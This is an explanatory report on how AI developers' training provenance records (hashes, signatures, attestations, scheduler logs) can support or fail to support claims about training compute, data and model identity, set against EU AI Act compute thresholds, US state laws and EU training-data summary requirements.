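# Training provenance records as evidence for claims about compute, data and model identity

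## Training records and the claims they are asked to support

A training provenance record is an AI developer's own account of how it made a model. It covers the data, code, settings, hardware, dates, copies of the model saved during training, and the finished model. Developers rely on such records when they tell a regulator how much computing a model took, tell a court which books they used to train it, or tell customers which model a safety report describes. The verifier is whoever has to decide whether to believe the claim, who may be a regulator, a court's expert, an auditor, or in some proposals another state.

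Verifiers have to rely on a record that the developer wrote. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril, Aguirre and Millet (2024) complained that transparency duties in laws such as the EU AI Act depend on taking the provider at its word. They expect competitive pressure and the improvised nature of experimental work to push ordinary developers, not only fraudsters, towards under-reporting how much training went into a product.

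### How developers train a large model

A large model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. In each training step, the software feeds the model a batch of data (text, for a language model), measures how far its predictions were from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A big run can repeat this step millions of times, on one batch after another. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment. Checkpoints let the developer restart after a crash. They are also good evidence of what the run did, since each one depends on the data the run had used by then.

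This first stage, learning from scratch on a large dataset, is pretraining. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe processes that may follow it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, and preference-based alignment continues it using people's rankings of answers. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. A finished model can therefore derive from several others, and much of the data and computing behind it may be documented in another model's record or in another company's.

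The arithmetic runs on thousands of specialised chips at once, and its total amount is the training compute. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

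which is over the 10^25 mark at which the EU AI Act adds duties. The total is a calculation from other entries in the record, and a wrong number of chips or days goes straight through to the answer.

### What goes into the record, and who writes it

Nobody types most of this in by hand. Experiment trackers, programs such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, collect the settings, dataset references and results of a run. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list six things that a developer can record and tie to a particular run:

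- the data: which datasets, in which versions, and how the developer sampled from them
- the code: the training scripts and their exact revisions
- the software environment, down to the versions of important libraries
- the settings, such as the batch size and the random seeds
- the hardware: the type of chip and the versions of its drivers
- the run itself: start and end times, and digital fingerprints of the logs and of the files that came out

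The list supports claims about data better than claims about compute. It records the type of chip but not the number of chips or how heavily they were used, so nobody can calculate total FLOP from it. The voluntary ingredients list for AI systems from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has the same gap. It has fields for the model's fingerprint, its training techniques, and the origin, licence and sensitivity of each dataset, but none for training compute.

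A lost training record cannot be recovered by training the model again. An engineer who loses the build log of an ordinary program can in principle rebuild the program and get the same log. Training runs vary with factors such as how work is scheduled on the chips and how arithmetic is rounded, so Cesarano and Monperrus consider the original record the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

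Software engineers already grade records by who produces them, using a standard called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Under SLSA's *Build* track, a level 1 record may be unsigned and is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2 a hosted platform generates and signs the record, and at level 3 the platform also keeps its signing key out of reach of the job it is running. *AIBoMGen* (2026) applies this idea to training. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, and the platform runs the job and signs the result with its own key. The prototype handles classification and regression on tables and images, which is far simpler than training a frontier language model. A developer that owns its own cluster is also the platform, so the higher levels lose the separation that makes them valuable unless an outsider or a device holds the key.

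### Claims about compute, data and identity

A compute claim is a claim about one number, and what usually matters is which side of a legal line the number falls on.

A data claim can be positive (the developer licensed everything it used) or negative (the training data does not include a certain novel). Negative claims are much harder to support, because a single file left out of the record can make one false without leaving a trace. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, point out that a proof of exactly which data trained a model would also establish how much compute was used, since the compute for a run follows from the size of the dataset. The reverse does not hold, because a correct total in FLOP is compatible with almost any data.

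An identity claim links a training run to a set of weights. Without that link, even an honest account of data and compute may describe the wrong model. Aguirre and Millet describe a case in which an auditor correctly certifies a model, but the provider then deploys a different one and users cannot tell.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With the common method SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. A file of weights many gigabytes long also gives 64 characters, and changing one weight produces a completely different string. The method works only if nobody can construct two different files with the same hash.

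The developer creates a digital signature from the file's hash and a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature means that the holder of the private key signed this file and nobody has altered it since.

A developer can also publish a file's hash and keep the file private, which is called a commitment. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file as long as the contents are hard to guess, so a developer would add random characters to a short record. If the developer later produces the file, the verifier can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same file. Commitments can also limit a developer's choices before a run starts. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the run's random seed from the dataset, so that the developer cannot search for a convenient starting point.

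Merkle trees make commitments practical for large collections. With eight data files, for example, the developer hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. It publishes only the root. To show later that file 3 belongs to the set, it hands over file 3 and three hashes: that of file 4, the joint hash of files 1 and 2, and the joint hash of files 5 to 8. The verifier computes the root from these and compares it with the published one. With a million files, the developer needs to supply only 20 hashes. Merkle trees also work for checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, commits the checkpoints from each pass through the data as a single root and keeps only the segments that it later draws for checking. A Merkle proof shows that a file is in the committed set, but not that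 the developer trained on that set.

Developers can also file signed statements with a third party. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes how this works. An independent service checks the signature, adds the statement to a register from which nobody can delete or reorder entries, and returns a receipt. The service does not have to examine the content, which may be encrypted.

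An attestation is generally a signed statement that a record, or some fact about a run, is true. The IETF standard reproduces two official US definitions, one for a signature over measurements that a device holds in hardware and one for a formal statement that someone has met certain requirements. So a manager's signature on a form and a chip's signature over its own state are both attestations, but they give a verifier very different reasons to believe them.

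Hardware-based records usually start with a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip present in most servers. As the machine starts, the system hashes the firmware, the boot program and critical system files, so altered software produces different hashes. In Aguirre and Millet's prototype, the chip then binds a run's code and data to the resulting weights. They call the resulting document unforgeable, a strong claim given that no third party had audited the system and it worked only for fine-tuning. Cesarano and Monperrus are more skeptical of such signed records. They argue that existing frameworks shift trust from the file to whoever attests to it, and that an attacker who controls the training environment can obtain a valid attestation for a corrupted run.

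### A signed false log

The developer with 10,000 chips in the earlier example trained for 90 days on twelve datasets, one of them a collection of pirated books. An employee records 25 days in the log and lists eleven datasets, leaving out the pirated books. The compute calculated from the log is then 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. The developer hashes the log, signs the hash and submits it to a public register, which returns a dated receipt.

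When a verifier examines the log months later, the log passes every check even though it is false about both the compute and the data. The hash matches, the signature is valid under the developer's public key, and the receipt is genuine. If the developer built a Merkle tree over its eleven datasets, the proof for each dataset is also valid.

The signature proves that the developer made this statement and that it has not changed since, but not that it was true when made. The signature is still useful because, if a cloud invoice or a former employee later points to 90 days, the developer cannot claim that it reported 90 all along or that somebody tampered with the file. According to the IETF standard, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable".

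### Four tests

A verifier can apply four tests to any training record. The record is *authentic* if it comes from the party named on it and nobody has altered it, *accurate* if it matches what happened, and *complete* if nothing that belongs in it is missing. It passes the *identity* test if it describes the model in question. The false log is authentic, but it is inaccurate about the days and incomplete about the datasets. It may well pass the identity test, since the developer had no reason to lie about the hash of the final weights.

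Cryptography alone settles only one of the four, authenticity. Even then, the verifier has to know from another source that the public key belongs to the developer and that nobody has stolen the private key.

A training record can partly support a claim about a model's identity. If the record contains a hash of the weights and the verifier has the weights, the verifier can compare them in minutes, with little room for dispute. But a hash identifies an exact file, and people use the word "model" more loosely. Developers often store the weights at lower numerical precision to make a model cheaper to run. The resulting version keeps the same name but has a different hash and behaves slightly differently. Customers who use the model over the internet don't have the file, so they can't make the comparison themselves.

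A verifier can't check the accuracy of a training record in the way a sceptic can check ordinary software, by rebuilding the program from its source and expecting the same hash. Two training runs with the same data and code generally end in different weights, so a mismatch proves nothing, and as Cesarano and Monperrus observe, the hash of a checkpoint shows nothing about how the developer produced it. To test accuracy, a verifier needs to check the computation itself, by re-running parts of it, by using a zero-knowledge proof (a proof about hidden data that reveals nothing else about the data), or by having a trusted program watch the run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines watching with re-running. Its software writes a signed entry for every training step, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step. The starting weights in each entry must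 match the final weights in the previous one, and the software recomputes a random selection of steps. For a model of 2 billion weights, small by current standards, training took at most 1.19 times as long. This is much better evidence than a signed log, but it depends on what Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption, that a developer who controls the script, the data pipeline and the memory cannot forge or modify the scrambled program that does the signing.

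A training record can be incomplete because it omits some of the data used in a run or because it omits a whole run. Choi and colleagues consider a developer who reports one dataset and secretly trains on additional data, as in the pirated-books case. Step-by-step records like Liu and Sharma's can address this, because undeclared data would move the weights in a way that the declared data does not explain. With a conventional record, a verifier has only the developer's word. An earlier version of the SLSA record format has a completeness field, which the builder sets to "true" to claim that it has listed everything. According to the same document, "there is no option but to trust the builder". A run that the developer never logged has no hash, signature or register entry, so a verifier can find it only through evidence from outside the record, such as chip inventories, electricity use, invoices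 and witnesses.

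## Compute thresholds in European and American law

Under the EU AI Act, a compute threshold determines which developers have the heaviest duties. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed under Article 51(2) to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. American lawmakers set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and ask for less information about it.

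### The presumption and the duty to notify

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give its interpretation of these rules and include an annex on how to count compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

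A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Providers reserve chips for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission then. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists, and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds the threshold.

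The first compute figure that reaches the Commission is often a forecast, made before any training record exists to support it. The provider's notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended asking for more details, including the number and type of chips for each phase of training, the expected efficiency, the size of the dataset, and the shortest and longest planned duration. These details would let an official redo the calculation without first having to ask the provider for the inputs, which the Commission has legal powers to demand.

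A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk when it notifies the Commission. It bears the burden of proving that its model, exceptionally, presents no such risk, and will usually argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results. Planned safety measures do not count in the provider's favour, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Officials also consider how far the compute total exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a reason to report a low figure even after admitting that it crossed the threshold.

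If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

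A provider that estimates its training compute to be below the threshold sends no notification. It must normally keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, training time and energy used, and produce it on request. But the Act exempts many free and open-source models from this duty unless they carry systemic risk. The exemption therefore depends partly on a compute estimate that the documentation would help officials check.

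### What the provider has to count

The annex's general rule is that a provider counts all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for pre-training, for fine-tuning, and for generating synthetic data (training examples written by another model) if the data is not publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges several sets of weights or starts training from existing ones, it adds the compute that went into those weights.

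The European Commission lets providers leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the staff learned something
- the training of the parent model in distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during fine-tuning
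- recomputed activations, which are intermediate results that the software deletes to save memory and then calculates again

These rules can move a model across the line. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on training. Beforehand it used a model with 400 billion weights to write 5 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), and it kept only a tenth of them. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, so the writing cost

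2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify. If it counted only the text it kept, the total would be 7.4 × 10^24 and it would not have to. The difference comes entirely from data the developer discarded, which engineers have little reason to keep records of. Read literally, the annex would also let the developer exclude the whole 4 × 10^24 by putting the synthetic dataset online, even though the model would be the same.

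The exemption for failed experiments is even harder to check. Compute used to generate discarded samples counts if those samples were part of producing data that the model used, but compute used for a failed synthetic data experiment whose results the developer discarded does not. The two jobs look alike on the chips. They differ in purpose, which is usually recorded only in a label or project name that an employee chose.

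Erben and colleagues had advised against excluding particular techniques, because monitoring software cannot measure how much of a chip's work belongs to each of several processes running on it. They would also have left reusable synthetic data out of the compute count entirely, because an auditor can hardly tell which parts of a dataset a model generated, or which model. The Commission had less freedom to leave it out, because the recitals to the Act list synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the total.

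The rule on existing weights creates a different difficulty. A company that starts from another developer's published model needs that developer's compute figure, and it may have no way to check it. (Whether a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider depends on a separate test, set at one third of the original compute.)

### A margin of 30 per cent

Providers may use any estimation method as long as the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a provider estimates 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total may therefore be anything from 0.56 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^25. The provider has followed the guidelines and has nothing to notify, but its model may exceed the legal threshold of 10^25. The same is true of any estimate between about 0.77 × 10^25 and the threshold.

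The margin does not raise the threshold, because guidelines cannot amend the Act. The Commission allows it because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before a run finishes. In return, it expects providers to document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result.

That documentation matters because "best judgement" refers to what the provider believed, and a 25% underestimate looks the same whether the provider guessed honestly at chip efficiency or picked a guess that gave the result it wanted. A dated note of the assumptions helps to tell these cases apart. Publishing a hash of the note before training began would help more, but the guidelines do not require it.

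### Two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

The annex describes two methods, and a provider may use either. Few developers publish enough information for others to try both, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in July 2024.

The first method works from the model's architecture. For most large language models that use all their weights on every token, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

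where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (another name for the weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, gave 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so

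C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also the total that Meta reported. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. Erben and colleagues put this back in and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more by their reckoning.

The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

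N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of the peak speed that the run achieved. On its model card, a public fact sheet about the model, Meta gives N and L already multiplied together, as 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, puts its peak at 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used. The Llama Team reported a utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% in a later stage with very long passages. At 41% the result is

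(3.084 × 10^7 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 19% above the first estimate. At 38% utilisation it would be 4.2 × 10^25, and at 43% it would be 4.7 × 10^25.

Idle chips may explain much of the gap. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 466 interruptions in 54 days and useful training for just over 90% of the elapsed time. If the hours on the model card include stoppages, and these took up 10% of the time, the hardware estimate drops to 4.05 × 10^25. This is almost identical to the more detailed estimate from the architecture, though the match may be a coincidence. Meta defines the hours only as "the total GPU time required for training each model", so it is unclear whether they include stoppages or the fine-tuning after pre-training.

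The discrepancy has no legal effect for Llama, because every version of the estimate is well above the EU threshold and well below 10^26. For a smaller model, it could determine whether the provider has to notify. With a quarter of Llama's tokens and chip-hours, the first formula gives 0.95 × 10^25 and the second gives 1.1 × 10^25. Only a provider that uses the second formula would have to notify, even though the two estimates are within 30% of each other.

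### Records behind each input

Each number in the two formulas has a different kind of record behind it, and each leaves something for the developer to decide.

| Input | Llama 3.1 405B | Record that would support it | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | The file of weights | Which parameters to count if the model uses only some of them for each token |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | Dataset lists, and logs of the number of steps and the size of each batch | Which phases of training to include, and how to treat steps repeated after a crash |
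| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | Job scheduler logs, cloud invoices | Which jobs belong to this model, and whether stopped time counts |
| Peak speed | 989 trillion operations a second | The manufacturer's data sheet, purchase records, and the run's settings | Which number format to assume if the run mixed several |
| Utilisation | 38–43% | Timings of individual training steps | How to average over a run whose speed varied |
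| Synthetic data and merged weights | Not in either estimate above | Logs of data generation, including discarded output, and the other models' records | Which jobs were failed experiments |

The parameter count is the easiest figure to verify, because anyone who has the weights can count them. Meta published Llama's weights, so anyone can check its parameter count. A verifier can't determine the token count from the weights, because the file is the same size whether the developer trained on 10 trillion tokens or 15 trillion, and has to check the logs instead.

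The peak speed on a chip's data sheet depends on the number format. NVIDIA gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 8-bit format FP8, twice the BF16 figure. The Commission wants every operation counted equally, whatever its precision. If a provider trained in FP8, measured utilisation against the FP8 peak and multiplied by the BF16 peak, it would report half the true total. Erben and colleagues recommend that when a chip uses several formats and their operations can't be separated, the provider should assume the smallest format, which gives the highest total.

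Utilisation is a more awkward input, since it is usually a calculated number. According to NVIDIA, an engineer obtains it like this:

U = (batch size × operations per example) ÷ (time per step × number of chips × peak speed).

The operations per example come from the model's architecture, as in the first method. When this utilisation figure, U, is put into the hardware formula, the number of chips and the peak speed cancel out. This leaves the number of steps times the batch size times the operations per example, which is the architecture estimate again. Llama's two results differ only because the inputs come from separate documents and one utilisation figure is used for a run in which utilisation varied. If a provider calculated U over its whole run, the two methods would always agree, even if it had invented the number of steps.

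### How an official could check the total

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators ask for both estimates. They would regard a more than tenfold gap between the two as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues accept that the comparison cannot detect fraud. A provider that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could report half its actual token count and half its actual chip-hours. Both methods would then give about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and their agreement would make the false figure look more reliable.

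An official would do better with a number recorded by someone other than the developer. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, because they bill for them. Rented capacity gives an upper limit on the size of a run, which is useful when that limit is below the threshold. But Meta trained Llama on its own clusters, so no cloud company had billing records for it. Erben and colleagues also note that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission would need foreign help, and that a developer could split its work among several cloud companies.

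Energy use, which providers already have to document, is another possible check, but only if the figure comes from a meter. Meta lists greenhouse gas emissions next to chip-hours for its three Llama 3.1 models, at about 290 tonnes of carbon dioxide per million hours for each. Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the hours, so the emissions can't confirm the hours. An electricity bill for the data centre would be separate evidence.

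An official without any access to the company could try to estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Models trained with more compute generally predict text better, and researchers have measured a regular relationship between the two, so an unexpectedly good model might indicate that its provider understated the total. Erben and colleagues suggest this method for spot checks on models that their providers place clearly below the threshold. A well-known objection to compute thresholds also weakens this evidence. Erben and colleagues discuss a 2024 critique in which Hooker argued that compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to capability, as small models often outperform larger ones. They agree that better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and add that synthetic data and newer training methods have further weakened the relationship. A provider whose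 model seems too good for its declared compute can therefore reply, often truthfully, that its engineers found a better method.

In November 2026 the advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of government, with support from two members of the European Parliament and from researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the letter argues that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. The signatories are right about the compute figure, because the provider chooses the method, supplies every input and decides which jobs count. The Commission sees a total only if the provider's own estimate is above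 the threshold. More technical staff would help the Commission check the totals it receives. To find totals that go unreported, it would also need evidence from outside the provider's records, such as reports from employees, whom the EU's whistleblower directive already protects.

### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first American rule to use a compute threshold for AI models. Companies had to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to describe their security measures and the results of safety tests. As Erben and colleagues describe, they also had to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second. The order did not itself require them to report each model's total in FLOP. A cluster of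 that size running at 40% utilisation takes 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the Commerce Department, which was to collect the reports, could have asked whether a company's declared models accounted for its computing capacity. The order set no penalty for a false report, but knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

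California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so the same model can have a lower total under California law than under the EU guidelines. The most extensive duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

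None of these duties requires a developer to file a compute total, and no state agency routinely checks one. A false total would break the ban on false statements only if a court treated it as a statement about catastrophic risk or about the framework. More likely, the developer would not state a total. A developer that privately calculates 0.9 × 10^26 publishes no framework and sends no reports, and the Attorney General would have to prove from other evidence that the true total was higher. Employees may be the most likely source of that evidence, and SB 53 protects those who report violations.

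New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. Like California's law, it centres on safety frameworks and incidents, and developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* in the trade publication The Paypers (November 2026). A company that registers accepts that it is over the thresholds, but this is far less informative than a FLOP total with its inputs. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

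Illinois has gone furthest towards outside checking. Its SB 315, a similar law signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor inside the company could compare a compute figure with scheduler logs and invoices if the audit's scope included compute. But only companies that already accept that the law applies to them will hire auditors, and the exact total matters little for those companies. A developer that claims to be just under the threshold has the strongest motive to understate its compute, but it would not have to arrange an audit.

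## Public summaries of training data in the EU and California

The EU and California require developers to describe their training data publicly, whereas developers report their compute totals to officials or keep them private. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This includes providers of open-source models and of models below the compute threshold. California has had a similar law, AB 2013, since January 2026. Neither law requires developers to publish the underlying records, so readers must rely on the developer's description.

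### The EU template

Providers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (24 July 2025). They must post the completed summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model, by the day they put the model on the EU market. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The maximum fines are the same as for failing to report a model above the compute threshold.

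The form starts with the provider's name, the model's name and the size of the training data. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Images, audio and video have similar boxes. The provider then describes six kinds of source.

| Source | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the others |
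| Private datasets from third parties | For data licensed from rightsholders, only that licences exist and whether they cover text, images, audio or video. For other private data, names if they are already public, and otherwise a general description |
| Data that the provider crawled from the internet | Names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that download web pages), the collection period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
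| User data | Whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it if they are on the market, and otherwise a description of them |
| Other sources | A description, for example of books the provider scanned or examples that people wrote for it |

The last part covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Providers must describe how they respected opt-outs, including which technical signals they followed. They must also describe in general terms how they kept illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the training data.

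A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. If a provider trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off is 300 billion tokens. A free online collection of 200,000 books, at about 130,000 tokens each, contains about 26 billion tokens, so the provider would not have to name it. The list of domains covers only the top tenth by amount of content, so it is unlikely to include an illustrator's personal website. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but providers can refuse.

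### Trade secrets and rightsholders

The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline". According to the Act's recitals, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and must take account of trade secrets. The Commission therefore asks for the most detail about data that is already public, and for little about licensed data, because the rightsholders already know what they licensed. It does not ask for a list of works or the proportions of each source in the mix.

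Under the same recitals, the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others "exercise and enforce their rights". Many of them think the template fails to do this. The European Federation of Journalists, which had repeatedly called for more detail, joined media and creative groups in criticising the final version (*European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*, 2025). Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that a coalition of 38 creator and rightsholder organisations also objected that the EU's measures do not give them enough information to exercise their rights.

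Some critics doubt that the secrets are worth protecting. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a think tank that had proposed a more demanding template, argues that the big developers all pre-train on much the same material, which is whatever public data they can get. If so, their lists of top domains would be nearly identical and reveal little. This is a good argument for publishing the domains but a weaker one for publishing the proportions, since two companies can crawl the same sites and then filter and weight the pages very differently.

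The rightsholders are right that a provider can complete the template perfectly without disclosing whether it used a particular novel. The Commission does not claim otherwise. The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the template correctly and demand changes, but it will not check whether the provider used specific content. The Commission refers disputes about that to mediation and the courts.

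### How well providers have filled it in

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a way to grade the summaries. It breaks the template down into 242 metrics, such as whether the provider gave a contact address or explained clearly how it chose parts of a dataset. An evaluator scored each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted the score by the metric's importance, and a second evaluator checked the results. Averages of the metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness gave a transparency score, and those for accessibility and comprehension gave a usefulness score. The evaluators left out questions that did not apply to a model, but treated optional fields as compulsory to reward providers who volunteered more.

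In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They did find four from smaller organisations, and a data card for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template without claiming to follow it. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft had answered the question of whether it used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

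These scores measure how well a provider filled in a form. "Completeness" means that the provider answered the questions, which is much weaker than listing every dataset. The evaluators judged correctness by reading the documents, without access to the training data, so a provider could invent a clear and detailed summary and get an A. Providers with simple data sources can also get good scores more easily. The image company Bria got an A for usefulness with a summary that disclosed fairly little, because it trained only on licensed data and the template requires little information about such data.

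Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, the group behind the study, published a new count on 7 August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports mostly C grades for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not specify which version they had used. None named the websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires this, and some did not name their crawlers, whose names website owners need in order to block them. The lab also complained of wording such as "may use", which leaves it unclear whether the provider did what the summary describes.

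The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries in a later count, which is undated but includes models from September. The lab had graded 64 of them and gave about 70% of those a C or C+ for transparency. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI did better than C+. The French company Pleias had overtaken Apertus with an A+ on both measures, and Phi-4 was still last. In an analysis it calls preliminary, the lab thought summaries were missing for another 46 models. One summary can cover several versions of a model.

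OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is typical of the large developers' models, with a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the company's crawler, GPTBot, and explains how website owners can block it. The field for domain names lists only types of site, such as "legal and government resources". The template has "Yes" and "No" boxes for whether the provider has signed licences with rightsholders, but OpenAI added and ticked a third box, "Other".

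The AI Accountability Lab cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary duty. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the office has also sent its first requests for information under the Act, asking more than 30 companies about their security and copyright practices. Officials could make providers fill in the missing domain names without changing the template. Checking whether the names are correct would require access to the crawlers' logs.

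### More than 10 trillion tokens

The size boxes cover such broad ranges that even a correctly ticked one reveals very little. Maynard compared 11 summaries in July 2026. Six reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and the other five reported between 1 billion and 10 trillion. The top group included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, but also SmolLM3, an open model from Hugging Face with only 3 billion parameters.

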